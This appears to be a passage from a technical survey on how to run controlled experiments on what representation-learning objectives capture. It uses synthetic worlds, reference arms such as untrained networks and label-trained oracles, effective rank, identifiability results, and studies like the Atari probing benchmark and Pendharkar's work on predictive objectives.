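A random test set would be a poor test in the tower world. With a million training episodes, each of the 59,049 towers would appear about 17 times, so a network could do well by memorizing them. The experimenter should instead reserve some combinations of factors for testing, while making sure that every individual value appears in training. For example, training might leave out every tower in which the second block sits far to the right and the fifth far to the left. The network would still see each of those positions in other towers. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses a split of this kind.

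Reserving combinations can change how often the network sees a factor. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) left squares rotated beyond 180 degrees out of the training pictures. The network would then have seen squares half as often as other shapes and might have done worse on them for that reason alone, so the researchers showed the remaining squares more often. In the tower world, the experimenter should also check that the reserved towers include enough that stand and enough that fall.

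Some new combinations differ more from the training data than others. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) sorts 240 combinations of colour, shape and size into those that appeared in training, those that differed from training in one factor, and those that differed in two. Scoring each group separately can show where a network starts to fail, which a single average would hide.

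### A separate setting for each property

An experimenter can test whether unpredictable detail makes a network lose the abstraction by dividing the floor into 400 cells instead of 20. This doubles the detail to 51.9 bits without changing the tower. Adding blocks would also increase the detail, but it would make the stability rule harder, enlarge the tower in the picture and change how many towers fall. If the network then failed, any of these changes could be the reason.

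The same reasoning applies to every property under study. The rate of random reversals determines how predictable the fall is, and the ball determines whether the fall has consequences. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) used this kind of setting to change a feature's predictability without changing its relevance to reward. Ke and colleagues made the number of causes, the density of their connections and the length of the chains adjustable for similar reasons.

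It is easy to overlook how an object's size in the picture can affect what a network learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a feature indicates the right answer from how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the correct label. The square's colour was right 90% of the time. When the circle was larger, a standard image network relied on its colour more than the best possible classifier would, even if that colour was less reliable than the square's. The researchers could measure this because they had generated the clues from a known distribution and could calculate the best classifier. In the tower world, a large ball could similarly lead a network to rely less on the blocks.

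### Choosing an existing environment

Still pictures are the simplest option. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 pictures of a white square, ellipse or heart. Every combination of shape, size, rotation and position appears exactly once, without noise. Matthey and colleagues intended it as a "unit test", a basic check that any good method should pass. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) is similar, with 480,000 pictures of coloured solids in a room. Nothing moves in either set, so there is no event like the fall to predict.

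Grid worlds add movement and actions, and they are usually simple enough to solve exactly. *NAVIX* (2024) rewrote a popular collection of them to run on graphics processors (GPUs), which cut experiments from a week to 15 minutes. Some grid worlds come with written goals or describe each cell by a code for the object in it, and an experimenter who wants to exclude human concepts has to remove both.

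Physics simulators offer richer events. BuGhanem, Capuano and colleagues (2026) collected 80 environments in *stable-envs-v1*, a mixture of physics tasks, mazes and games. Training a network with 18 million weights for 1,000 steps on one GPU took them 211 seconds in a two-room maze and 291 seconds in a task with a cube. A full training run takes many more steps.

Board games have exact rules, and the position after each move is known. If the moves are random, the best possible score is also easy to calculate. With ten equally likely legal moves, no predictor can expect to predict the next one correctly more than 10% of the time. The main drawback is that move notation already includes labels for some features of the board, as in the chess games that Karvonen's model learned from.

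| Environment | What is known | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of still pictures | Every factor in every picture | About 1.8 GPU-hours per model on average for Locatello and colleagues | Time, actions and events |
| Moving dot | Position and action at each step | Under one GPU-hour per run for Sobal and colleagues | Objects that affect one another |
| Grid worlds | The complete state, and often the best strategy | 15 minutes for some experiments that used to take a week | Smooth motion and most physics |
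| Physics simulators | The complete physical state | 211 to 291 seconds per 1,000 training steps for BuGhanem and colleagues | Usually an exact best score |
| Board games | The rules and every position | Very little to simulate, since there may be no pictures to draw | Nuisance detail and physical events |

Researchers can also use a world that wasn't built for research, but finding its factors takes work. Anand and colleagues studied annotated program code to find where 22 Atari games store the positions of players, enemies and other things in memory. They identified 308 variables.

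A short purpose-built program is probably the best choice for the tower, since none of these options fits it exactly and the stability rule takes only a few lines of code. Sprite sets have no events, and a full physics simulator would produce realistic landings but no simple formula for their probabilities.

### What short runs make possible, and what small worlds lose

Short runs give the quick turnaround that Bengio wanted, and they also make comparisons fairer because they leave time for tuning. Sobal and colleagues tried 100 random training configurations for each type and level of noise, and ran the best one three times. Reconstruction failed against a changing background of random pixels when they kept the configuration that worked best without noise, but it succeeded when they tuned for that background. If each run had taken ten hours, 100 trials would have taken about six weeks on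 one GPU, and few people would have done that tuning.

But making a world smaller can change the problem. If the tower had two blocks and the floor four cells, the landing positions would carry only 4 bits, so learning about stability would improve the prediction of the whole final scene by about 24% instead of 5%. An objective that teaches a network the abstraction in the small version could easily fail to do so in the larger one. It is safer to save time by drawing smaller pictures or training a smaller network, while keeping the ratio of detail to abstraction unchanged.

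Small worlds also make memorisation easier. A network that can store all 59,049 towers can fit them without learning a general rule, which is one more reason to test it on reserved combinations. Some concepts may also appear only where many things interact over a long time. A failure in a small world proves that an objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in natural data. A success is even weaker evidence about larger worlds, which contain more irrelevant details that the network could learn instead.

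### Checking the result in a world that looks different

The easiest check is to change only the appearance. In BuGhanem and colleagues' environments, an experimenter can restore a physical state exactly and redraw it with different visual properties. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) also lets experimenters adjust shapes, sizes and physical properties such as friction. These tests should reveal whether a result depends on the colour of the background. They can also reveal problems that a comparison between entirely different environments would miss, as an earlier version, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026), argued.

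A stronger check replaces the scene and its rule but keeps the amounts of information the same. For the tower, the second world could show six weights on a beam, seen from above. The beam tips if the weights are too far out of balance, with 5% of results reversed, and each weight then slides into one of 20 slots at random. The detail still carries 25.9 bits and the outcome 1 bit, and the best possible accuracy is still 95%. If one objective beats another in both worlds, the cause is probably something the worlds share, such as the ratio of detail to abstraction. If the objectives rank differently in the two worlds, the experimenter can alter the first world one property at a time until it behaves like the second.

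The measurements may also need adjusting for each world. Pendharkar repeated an experiment in a second world with a different background texture and a marker for the agent. In the first world, the networks that had lost the feature under study still used about 40 independent directions in their representations, which showed that the representations had not collapsed. In the second world, even a network that had kept the feature perfectly used only about three, because the pictures varied in fewer ways. A threshold for collapse chosen in the first world would have wrongly flagged that network.

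## Changing the objective and nothing else

An experimenter can train one network to reconstruct pictures of the tower world and another to predict its own next representation, then probe both for whether the tower is stable. If the predicting network scores higher, the reason may be its objective, but it may also be a larger encoder, a better learning rate or luckier starting weights.

### What to hold constant

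The encoder should be identical in every arm of the experiment. Pendharkar used a byte-identical encoder for all the objectives in the 2026 study. An objective usually also needs extra parts, such as a decoder that redraws the picture or a predictor that estimates the next representation. These parts have to differ between objectives, so the experimenter discards them after training and probes only the encoder.

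Every arm should also learn from the same episodes. This is easy with recorded episodes but hard when each agent explores for itself, because an intrinsic reward that changes the agent's behaviour also changes its encoder's input. In their study of Atari games, Anand and colleagues collected frames with agents whose behaviour did not depend on the objective under test. One set of frames came from agents that moved at random and another from agents that had already learned to play.

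Using the same optimiser settings for every objective can be unfair, because different objectives produce error values of different sizes, and a learning rate that suits one can be far too high for another. Giving each objective the same number of tuning trials is often fairer. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) compared six variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each picture into a small noisy code and then reconstructs the picture from that code. All six had the same architecture, optimiser settings and batch size. The researchers trained each variant at six strengths of the extra term that sets it apart from an ordinary VAE.

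Choosing the setting with the best probe score after tuning brings labels into a method that is supposed to work without them, because the score depends on the true factors. The choice may not carry over to other data either. When Locatello and colleagues reused the best setting with a new seed, it matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data and measure, but only 54.9% of the time when they redrew both at random. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably predict disentanglement. Experimenters should therefore report the results for every setting they try.

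The random seed, which fixes a network's starting weights, also affects the results. Suppose probe accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three seeds per objective, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4 points, so seed differences alone could easily produce a 5-point lead. With 50 seeds, the number Locatello and colleagues used, the standard error falls to 1 point. Three seeds can be enough if every run clearly finds or clearly misses a feature. Most results in Pendharkar's study were this clear, but one average of 0.67 combined a seed that reached 1.00 with two that stayed near chance.

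The probe needs separate data. Anand and colleagues trained each probe on 35,000 frames, used another 5,000 to decide when to stop, and computed the score on 10,000 more. They made sure no frame appeared in both the training and test sets.

### Reference arms and the mistakes they catch

An untrained network has the same architecture as the others but keeps its random starting weights. Comparing the trained networks with it keeps the experimenter from crediting training with information that was there from the start. Random filters preserve much of the information in a picture, and a probe can often use it. Suppose the probe for stability is right 72% of the time after latent prediction and 70% of the time on the untrained network. Training added only 2 points, even though the probe beats guessing by 22.

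Comparison with reconstruction can help explain why latent prediction fails. If latent prediction loses the ball's position, the ball may have been too faint to detect, or the representation too small to hold its position. If a network with the same encoder keeps the position when trained to reconstruct the image, neither explanation holds. If reconstruction also loses the position, the result is harder to interpret, because a small object covers few pixels and so adds little to the reconstruction error.

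A network trained on the true labels can stand in for the oracle, and it also helps to interpret low scores. Stability depends on sums of offsets, which an encoder may compute poorly even when every offset is visible. If the label-trained network is right only 60% of the time, low scores from networks trained with other objectives are weak evidence against those objectives.

A fourth arm tests the probe or other measure itself. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) replaced the representation with random numbers unrelated to the input, which ought to score about zero. Several common measures gave higher scores as the number of dimensions grew relative to the number of samples, because with enough random dimensions, some will match a factor by chance.

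### Effective rank

When a probe fails, the network may have dropped one feature while still representing everything else in detail, or its whole representation may have collapsed, as it tended to in one version of the labyrinth experiment. Effective rank helps distinguish the two cases by estimating how many independent directions the representation uses.

To calculate it, the experimenter feeds many pictures to the encoder and stacks the representations as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's singular values, σ(1) to σ(m), measure how strongly the rows extend along each of m perpendicular directions. The experimenter divides each value by their total and takes the exponential of the entropy:

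p(i) = σ(i) / (σ(1) + … + σ(m))

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) ln p(i))

If four directions are equally strong and the rest are empty, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the total and three others for 1% each, it is about 1.2.

The figures of about 40 and about three directions in Pendharkar's two worlds are effective ranks, out of a possible 128. The reconstructing network kept the feature with a rank of about three, so it is safer to compare each arm with reconstruction in the same world than to use a fixed threshold.

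The experimenter should subtract the average representation before computing the effective rank, since a large constant shared by all pictures would otherwise look like one dominant direction. They should also report the total variance, because the effective rank is calculated by dividing by that total, which removes scale. A representation that has shrunk almost to a point can still have a high effective rank if the little variation left is evenly spread.

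### Why no objective acts alone

Even a perfectly controlled comparison cannot show that an objective found the factors without help. The 2018 study by Locatello and colleagues contains the theorem behind the earlier example of the tower's offsets. Take two or more independent factors z(1), …, z(d) with a joint density p(z) = p(z(1)) × … × p(z(d)). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f with both of these properties:

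- Almost everywhere, every derivative ∂f(i)/∂z(j) is nonzero, so each new variable depends on all the original factors.
- f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z.

A second simulator could therefore use the mixed variables f(z) as its factors and, with an adjusted drawing program, produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A method that receives only the pictures cannot distinguish the two simulators, and a representation that is disentangled for one is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that this remains true even with infinite data.

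A dot on a plane shows why the mixed offsets worked. Its horizontal position a and vertical position b are independent standard Gaussian variables, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (a − b)/√2

v = (a + b)/√2

The joint density of a and b is

p(a, b) = (1/2π) exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

It depends only on a² + b². Squaring u and v and adding them gives the same sum, because the terms −ab and +ab cancel. A rotation does not stretch or shrink areas either, so the density of the new pair is

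p(u, v) = (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2)

This is the product of two standard Gaussian densities, so u and v are also independent standard Gaussian variables. But moving the dot one unit to the right changes both u and v by about 0.71. A drawing program that receives u and v can recover a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (v − u)/√2 and draw the same dot. Rotating by any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees also mixes a and b, so there are infinitely many mixed versions.

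Rotation alone does not work for most other distributions. For example, if a and b are uniform, their values fill a square, and rotating the square produces a diamond. But one can convert each factor to a bell curve by matching percentiles, rotate, and then convert back.

A linear probe gives the original and rotated representations of the Gaussian pair the same score, because it can recover a exactly from the rotated one by adding u and v and dividing by √2. The two representations differ only on a measure of whether a single number tracks a. For other distributions the mixing is generally nonlinear, so a linear probe may also fail to recover a.

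Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of pictures and found that, on average, the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. The objective and the strength of its extra term together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. But all six objectives were variants of the VAE, so the choice between reconstruction and prediction could matter more.

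### What can break the tie

Something has to favour a and b over u and v. Researchers call factors identifiable when the available information is enough to recover them, apart from agreed harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Every guarantee of identifiability depends on assumptions.

**Time.** Suppose the correlation between consecutive frames is 0.9 for a and 0.1 for b, and neither factor affects the other. The current a then does not help predict the next b, but the current u has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with the next v. An objective that favours variables whose pasts predict only their own futures would therefore select a and b. If the correlation were 0.9 for both factors, u would have zero correlation with the next v, and the objective could not distinguish a and b from u and v. This approach assumes that the factors evolve separately and at different speeds.

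When an agent pushes the dot sideways, a changes alone, while u and v change together. The objective that Thomas and colleagues tested in their maze uses this kind of difference. It relies on the agent's controls lining up with the factors. If an agent could push only along the diagonals, it would change u or v alone, and the same objective would favour the rotated pair.

**Interventions.** The experimenter can also change one factor in the simulator, keep the others fixed, and give the network the pictures from before and after. This works even for factors that no agent could move, but the objective has to use the fact that only one factor changed. Interventions give the network more information about the factors than time does, because the experimenter has already decided what counts as one factor. For example, picture pairs in which the dot moves diagonally would teach the network u and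 v.

In the version of the tower world with nine inputs for each block, an encoder's architecture could restrict each number in its representation to one block's inputs. The encoder then could not mix the offsets of different blocks, whatever its objective, but this works only because the inputs already separate the blocks. Convolutional filters and optimisers also favour some solutions over others, in ways that are harder to predict.

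An objective's success therefore always depends on the encoder and the structure of the data. If latent prediction recovers a factor from video, it may do so partly because of how quickly the factor changes.

### The Atari benchmark

Anand and colleagues chose video games partly because earlier work had argued that the true factors cannot be recovered without information about time. They compared objectives on 22 games, using the same basic encoder and a representation of 256 numbers for each method. They then trained linear probes to predict variables such as the positions of players and enemies. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a probe finds most of the cases that have a given value and raises few false alarms.

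One objective, contrastive predictive coding (CPC), trains a network to pick out the representation of the true future from several alternatives. The researchers' own method, ST-DIM, does something similar with consecutive frames and also compares small patches of the picture. The last column below places each method on a scale from the untrained network (0%) to the label-trained one (100%).

| Method | Mean F1 | Position between untrained and label-trained |
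|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 0.14 | −79% |
| VAE | 0.40 | −11% |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0% |
| Predicting the next frame's pixels | 0.58 | 37% |
| CPC | 0.61 | 45% |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 63% |
| Trained on the true labels | 0.82 | 100% |

Training the VAE slightly lowered its average score compared with the untrained network. A comparison with guessing alone would have hidden this, because the VAE's average is still far above guessing. In the game Freeway, the VAE scored 0.01, the same as guessing, while the untrained network scored 0.50. The effective rank of the VAE's Freeway encoder would help show whether its representation had collapsed.

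The averages hide large differences between variables. The game Boxing displays a clock, which is enough to tell one moment from another, so CPC can do well on its own objective by encoding the clock. It scored 0.79 on the clock but only 0.19 on the player's horizontal position. Pixel prediction scored 0.27 on the clock and 0.54 on the position, probably because the boxers cover more pixels than the clock.

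The study's cleanest comparison is between ST-DIM and a version that compared only whole frames. The whole-frame version scored 0.81 on the clock and 0.13 on the player's position, while ST-DIM scored 0.92 and 0.56. Most of the patches that ST-DIM compares do not contain the clock, so the network has to use something else to match them. The two versions differ only in the objective, so the results are good evidence that changing it caused the gain.

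But an experimenter can't change one property of the clock in a finished game while keeping the others fixed. The clock is predictable, takes many values and covers few pixels, and any of these properties could affect whether a network learns it. Experimenters can vary them separately in purpose-built worlds like those in Pendharkar's later study, which also reported effective rank beside every probe score.

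### Number-selective units with and without training

Some neurons in monkeys' brains respond most strongly to a particular number of items. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in a network trained to classify about 1.2 million photographs. They showed it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots, in three styles that varied the dots' size, spacing and shape. They counted a unit as number-selective if its response depended significantly on the number of dots, but not on the style or the interaction between the two.

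Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed. A small additional network using only these units was 81% accurate at classifying whether two pictures had the same number of dots, where chance is 50%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that number selectivity can emerge "simply as a by-product of exposure to natural visual stimuli". They also credited mechanisms built into the visual system, which their architecture imitates. But they reported no results from an untrained network, so they could not separate the effect of exposure from that of the architecture.

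Two groups soon supplied such a control. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of a trained network and still found number-selective units. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the sizes of the learned weights, so newly drawn random weights are a cleaner control. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, used new random weights and found that 12.8% of units were number-selective, a larger share than in the trained network.

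Kim, Jang and colleagues published their full study in 2021. *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021), an article in their university's KAIST Breakthroughs, reports that the units let an untrained network compare numbers even when the total area of the dots suggested the wrong answer. The group traced the selectivity to units in earlier layers whose responses steadily rise or fall with number. A unit that combines input from both kinds can respond most strongly to a number in between. This explanation requires the architecture and random variation in the weights, but no training objective.

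Zhang and Wu also questioned the test. When they increased the number of pictures for each combination of number and style from 7 to 20, the share of selective units in the trained network fell to about 2%, and at 80 pictures it reached zero. They attributed the original result to the small sample.

Chance alone does not explain the 9.6%, however. If no unit responded to anything, the test would pass about 1% of them, or roughly 370 units. More likely, many units respond to number and, more weakly, to style. With few pictures, the test misses the weaker response and passes these units, but with more pictures it detects that response and rejects them. The fall to zero therefore shows that no unit responded to number alone, but the layer as a whole could still contain information about number.

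Later work supports this distinction. *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (Brandes, Groot and Alhama, 2025) tested networks on 16,000 pictures of everyday objects. In a network trained to recognise numbers, only 0.05% of units passed a similar test for selectivity, yet the network could classify numbers even for objects it had never seen. A network trained only to recognise objects had more selective units, 0.39%, but was poor at classifying numbers. So counting selective units is a bad way to find out what a network represents about number.

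It is less clear whether training on objects adds any information about number. Brandes and colleagues concluded that this training is not enough, but they noted that Chapalain and colleagues had decoded number from an object-trained network in 2024. The 2024 task used six widely spaced numbers instead of 16 closely spaced ones, which may explain the difference. Settling the question would require decoding the same numbers from trained and untrained networks, using all the units and the same pictures.

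### Attributing an effect

Suppose a probe for stability reaches 90% under objective A and 70% under objective B, both with a convolutional encoder. With a transformer, it reaches 70% under both. The 20-point gain depends on combining objective A with the convolutional encoder. If shuffling the frames also removes the gain, it depends on their order too. An experimenter can detect these two dependencies only by changing the encoder and the data in separate arms.

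| Arm | What it changes | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| A second objective | Only the objective | A difference larger than the variation between seeds is an effect of the objective, for this encoder and these data |
| Untrained network | Removes training | If it matches the trained network, the architecture and the input explain the score |
| Random numbers | Removes all information about the input | A score above chance means the probe or measure is at fault |
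| Reconstruction | Trains the same encoder to redraw the input | If it keeps a feature that another objective lost, the feature was visible and the encoder could hold it |
| Training on true labels | Gives the network the answer | If it fails, the encoder, the input or the training budget may be the cause |
| Both objectives with another encoder | The architecture | If the gain disappears, it depends on combining the objective with the first encoder |
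| Both objectives with shuffled frames | Removes temporal order from the data | If the gain disappears, the objective was using time |
| Each objective on the other agent's recordings | Which agent collected the data | If the high score follows the recordings, exploration explains it |

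## What prediction objectives kept and discarded in controlled tests

A network can learn to predict the next picture, its own next representation or an expert's next move. These objectives favour different features. In a toy environment, an experimenter can see which features a network kept, which it lost, and often why.

### A bit that decides the reward but changes at random

Pendharkar tested what happens to a feature that an agent needs but cannot predict. In the main world, each picture is 12 by 12 pixels and shows a pattern of waves that moves in a perfectly regular way. On top of the waves, a 3-by-3 patch in one corner shows a single bit.

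The study varied two properties of the bit, giving four versions of the world. The bit is controllable if the agent's action changes it. It is relevant if it determines the reward, which is 1 when the action matches the bit and 0 otherwise. For an uncontrollable bit, a separate setting p is the probability that the bit keeps its value at the next step. In the main experiments p is 0.5, so the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Changing p does not change the bit's relevance, so if a network keeps a relevant bit at high p and loses it at low p, irrelevance cannot be the reason.

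Six objectives shared the same encoder, and a seventh network learned from the true value of the uncontrollable but relevant bit. The table shows how accurately a linear probe recovered that bit in the main world and in a grid world with a different background, averaged over three seeds. Guessing scores 0.50, and Pendharkar counted a bit as kept if the probe scored at least 0.75.

| Objective | Signal besides the pictures | Main world | Grid world |
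|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latent prediction | None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction, given the action | Actions | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Latent prediction with a controllability term | Actions | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Latent prediction with inverse dynamics (inferring the action from its effect) | Random actions | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Latent prediction with reward | Rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 |
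| Training on the true bit | Labels | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All four predictive objectives without reward lost the bit, although their effective ranks showed that the representations had not collapsed. The scores of 0.60 and 0.61 varied widely between seeds.

A simplified calculation shows why prediction works against the bit. Suppose one number in the representation is +1 when the bit is on and −1 when it is off. The best prediction of its next value is 2p − 1 times its current value, and the average squared error is

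1 − (2p − 1)²

At p = 0.5 the error is 1, the number's entire variance. It falls to 0.36 at p = 0.9 and to zero at p = 1. A number that follows the waves can always have zero error, so the network lowers its loss by representing the waves and leaving out the bit. The real loss also has terms that prevent collapse, but results from a third world, with 32-by-32 pictures, fit the calculation. Latent prediction scored 1.00 when the bit never changed and 0.61 when p was 0.5. Reconstruction scored 1.00 in both cases, because the patch contributes to the reconstruction error whatever happens next.

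When Pendharkar increased the representation from 16 to 1,024 numbers, the score for latent prediction in the main world rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, so too small a representation does not explain the failure.

The study's networks also lost some predictable information. When the agent controls the bit, the bit's next value follows from its current value and the action. A network whose objective receives the action could therefore learn to predict the bit perfectly, but the one trained this way still scored 0.51 on it. This may be because the actions were random. If an action toggles the bit, neither the action nor the current bit alone helps predict the next value, so early in training the network would gain almost nothing by encoding the bit. The controllability term raised the average for controllable bits to 0.67, but the gain came from a single seed, so it is weak evidence that the term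 helps.

### What reward and expert actions give away

With reward added, the network kept both relevant bits at 1.00, including the one the agent could not control, and left both irrelevant bits near chance. Reconstruction kept all four bits.

Reward labels on 2% of the 20,000 training transitions, or 400 transitions, were enough for the probe to just pass the threshold, with a score of 0.77. The probe scored 0.72 with labels on 1% of transitions and 1.00 with labels on 5%.

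However, this remedy looks easier in this toy world than it would usually be. The reward is 1 only when the action matches the bit, so every successful action reveals the bit's value, which makes the reward almost a label for the concept. A single reward would reveal much less in a task that gives one only after many steps. The experiment therefore shows that reward can make a network keep a feature that prediction discards, but it provides little evidence about how many rewards a harder task would need.

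Actions can also reveal the bit. Inverse dynamics scored 0.52 when the agent moved at random. When the agent usually chose the best action, it scored 1.00 with no reward in the training data, because the best action always equals the bit. Recordings of a skilled agent, like recordings of human play, therefore contain information about what matters to the agent.

Pendharkar ran no tests on large pretrained models, so it remains open whether they lose such features too.

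### How far ahead the network predicts

Ratzon and Barak studied when prediction produces an orderly representation in a world without randomness. The world is a line of S positions. The network receives one-hot codes for a position s and an action a, which can be any jump from −A to A, and learns to output the position s + a. The longest jump, A, is the prediction horizon.

The codes contain no information about which positions are neighbours, such as 5 and 6. The activity in the network's last hidden layer still formed an orderly curve with neighbouring positions side by side, but only when the horizon was long enough. To find the turning point, Ratzon and Barak measured how many dimensions the activity used and recorded the shortest horizon at which 90% of the total drop in dimensions had occurred. This horizon grew in proportion to S, so a line twice as long needed jumps twice as long.

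The objective alone cannot explain the difference. A network that can handle long jumps can also handle short ones, so the orderly solution scores perfectly at every horizon, but so do many disorderly solutions. Something in the training process must favour one kind of solution over the other.

### Why depth matters

The main experiments used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. The product of the L matrices is a single matrix W, so extra layers do not let the network compute anything new, but they do change which W training produces.

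Earlier theorems describe the result for classification. Among all the solutions that score the right answer above every wrong one by a fixed margin, training approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights across the layers. In terms of the singular values σ(i) of W, this is the solution with the smallest

cost(W) = (Σ σ(i)^(2/L))^(L/2)

Suppose one solution has four singular values of 1 and another has a single singular value of 3.

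| Layers | Cost of four values of 1 | Cost of one value of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3 |

A single layer favours the solution that spreads over four directions, while ten layers strongly favour the one that uses a single direction. This preference for fewer directions is called a low-rank bias. It fits Ratzon and Barak's observation that deeper networks used fewer dimensions but had smaller margins.

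### Why the horizon matters

A low-rank bias produces order only if a few directions are enough to solve most of the task. To find out when this is true, Ratzon and Barak examined the least-squares linear fit from the inputs to the outputs. The fit links each position to a band of positions that a jump can reach. As A grows, the band widens and a few smooth directions account for more of the fit. The strongest direction adds the position and the action as ordinary numbers, which is the order the experimenter hoped to find.

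The participation ratio measures how far a matrix depends on a few directions:

PR = (Σ σ(i))² / Σ σ(i)²

Four equal singular values give a ratio of 4. Values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 169/103, or about 1.6. For a line whose ends join to form a ring, Ratzon and Barak derived an approximate formula for the part of the fit that handles positions. With m = 2A + 1 possible actions, it is

PR = S³ / (m(S² + mS − m²))

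| Positions on the ring | Longest jump | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 32.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 200 | 20 | 4.2 |

Doubling the ring while keeping the same jumps roughly doubles the ratio. Doubling the jumps as well brings it back to about 4. The experiments found this same proportional relationship.

The argument has gaps. Ratzon and Barak could not prove the result for a line, although the ratio they computed there fell in much the same way. A linear network cannot solve the task at all on a ring, so the formula and the theorem about depth apply to different environments. Nonlinear networks did become orderly on the ring at long horizons, but there is no full theory for them. It is also unclear why the strongest direction is so orderly.

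A longer horizon also changes the training data. A line of 100 positions has 298 valid position-action pairs when A is 1 and 7,550 when A is 50. Ratzon and Barak treat this as part of the explanation, since a network that memorises has more to store while addition stays equally simple. The experiment also helps the network by giving a jump such as "three to the right" the same code at every position, so the network doesn't have to learn that it is the same movement.

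### Whether the horizon effect extends to other worlds

In one of several further tests, Ratzon and Barak had a recurrent network move along a corridor of 30 positions one step at a time and predict each new position. Order appeared only when the sequences were long, so the effect does not depend on coding a long jump as a single action.

In another test, observations changed smoothly within each of four rooms and abruptly between them. With a short horizon, a nonlinear network mostly copied the similarities already present in its input. With a longer horizon, it represented the rooms as a single continuous line, which is closer to a concept of location.

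In a third test, the network received a picture of a handwritten digit and a number to add, and had to draw the result. Networks trained with larger numbers drew the right digit more often for combinations missing from training, though results varied widely among the 3,000 runs.

In networks that learn by reducing prediction errors locally in each layer, the representation was simplest when A was about half of S and became more complicated when A was longer.

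In Bengio's proposal, the verifier compares a statement c(t−k) with the state h(t) observed k steps later. Changing this prediction horizon, k, could change what the encoder learns even if the rest of the objective stays the same. In the tower world, training a network to predict only the next frame might do little to make it represent stability, while training it to predict the scene after the ball has rolled would do more.

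### A signal among 100 dimensions of noise

Discarding unpredictable information is useful when it is only noise, but harmful when the agent needs it. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, built a world where the unpredictable information is only noise. Each observation is a list of 102 numbers. Two give the position of a dot, which an action moves by 0.3 in one of four directions. The simulator draws the other 100 at random at every step.

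The researchers trained encoders on reconstruction, a temporal objective, or an equal mixture of the two. The temporal objective was contrastive, meaning the network had to match the current representation to the true next observation among 256 candidates. Like latent prediction, this objective favours predictable features, but it also penalises giving every observation the same representation. Scardecchia and Yang tested latent prediction only on robot videos.

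With a representation of 100 numbers and three seeds, the results were as follows.

| Objective | Rebuilding the observation | Predicting the next representation |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Good | No easier than predicting the raw observation |
| Contrastive prediction | Very poor | Error about a hundred times lower than with reconstruction |
| Both | Nearly as good as with reconstruction | Error almost 50 times lower than with reconstruction |

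Reconstruction recovered the dot's position well only when the representation was almost as large as the observation. All 102 numbers in the observation vary by about the same amount, so the two that describe the dot account for only about 2% of the reconstruction error. When the representation has room for ten numbers, keeping those two reduces the error about as much as keeping any other two. The mixture recovered the position at every size tested, from 10 to 100.

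The mixture might work less well with some kinds of noise. If the simulator drew the 100 random numbers once per trajectory and kept them fixed, they would distinguish the true next observation from the other candidates almost perfectly, since those come mostly from different trajectories. The contrastive objective could then favour the noise over the dot, much as fixed backgrounds interfered with the predictive networks in the moving-dot experiments.

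For the robot videos, Scardecchia and Yang started with a pretrained image autoencoder and trained it further with different objectives until all versions reconstructed equally well. They then trained the same video model on each set of representations. Adding latent prediction to reconstruction reduced the video model's pixel error by 3.0% on familiar robot setups and by 14.0% on unfamiliar ones. Adding a term for predicting future pixels barely helped.

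However, the version with latent prediction needed about 35 times as many updates to reach the same reconstruction quality, so the extra training could have caused the gain. A second experiment gave every autoencoder 80,000 updates and let the decoder see an earlier frame. With this decoder, latent prediction still reduced the error on unfamiliar setups by about 12%, although it raised the error on familiar ones by 2%. This makes extra training a less likely explanation. But nobody knows all the factors behind a robot video, so the experiment cannot show which concepts latent prediction added or removed.

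### Subgoals in networks that predict actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings of agents pursuing goals. The main objective was to predict the agent's next action from its observations so far, and some runs added a term for predicting the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards and no description of the goals.

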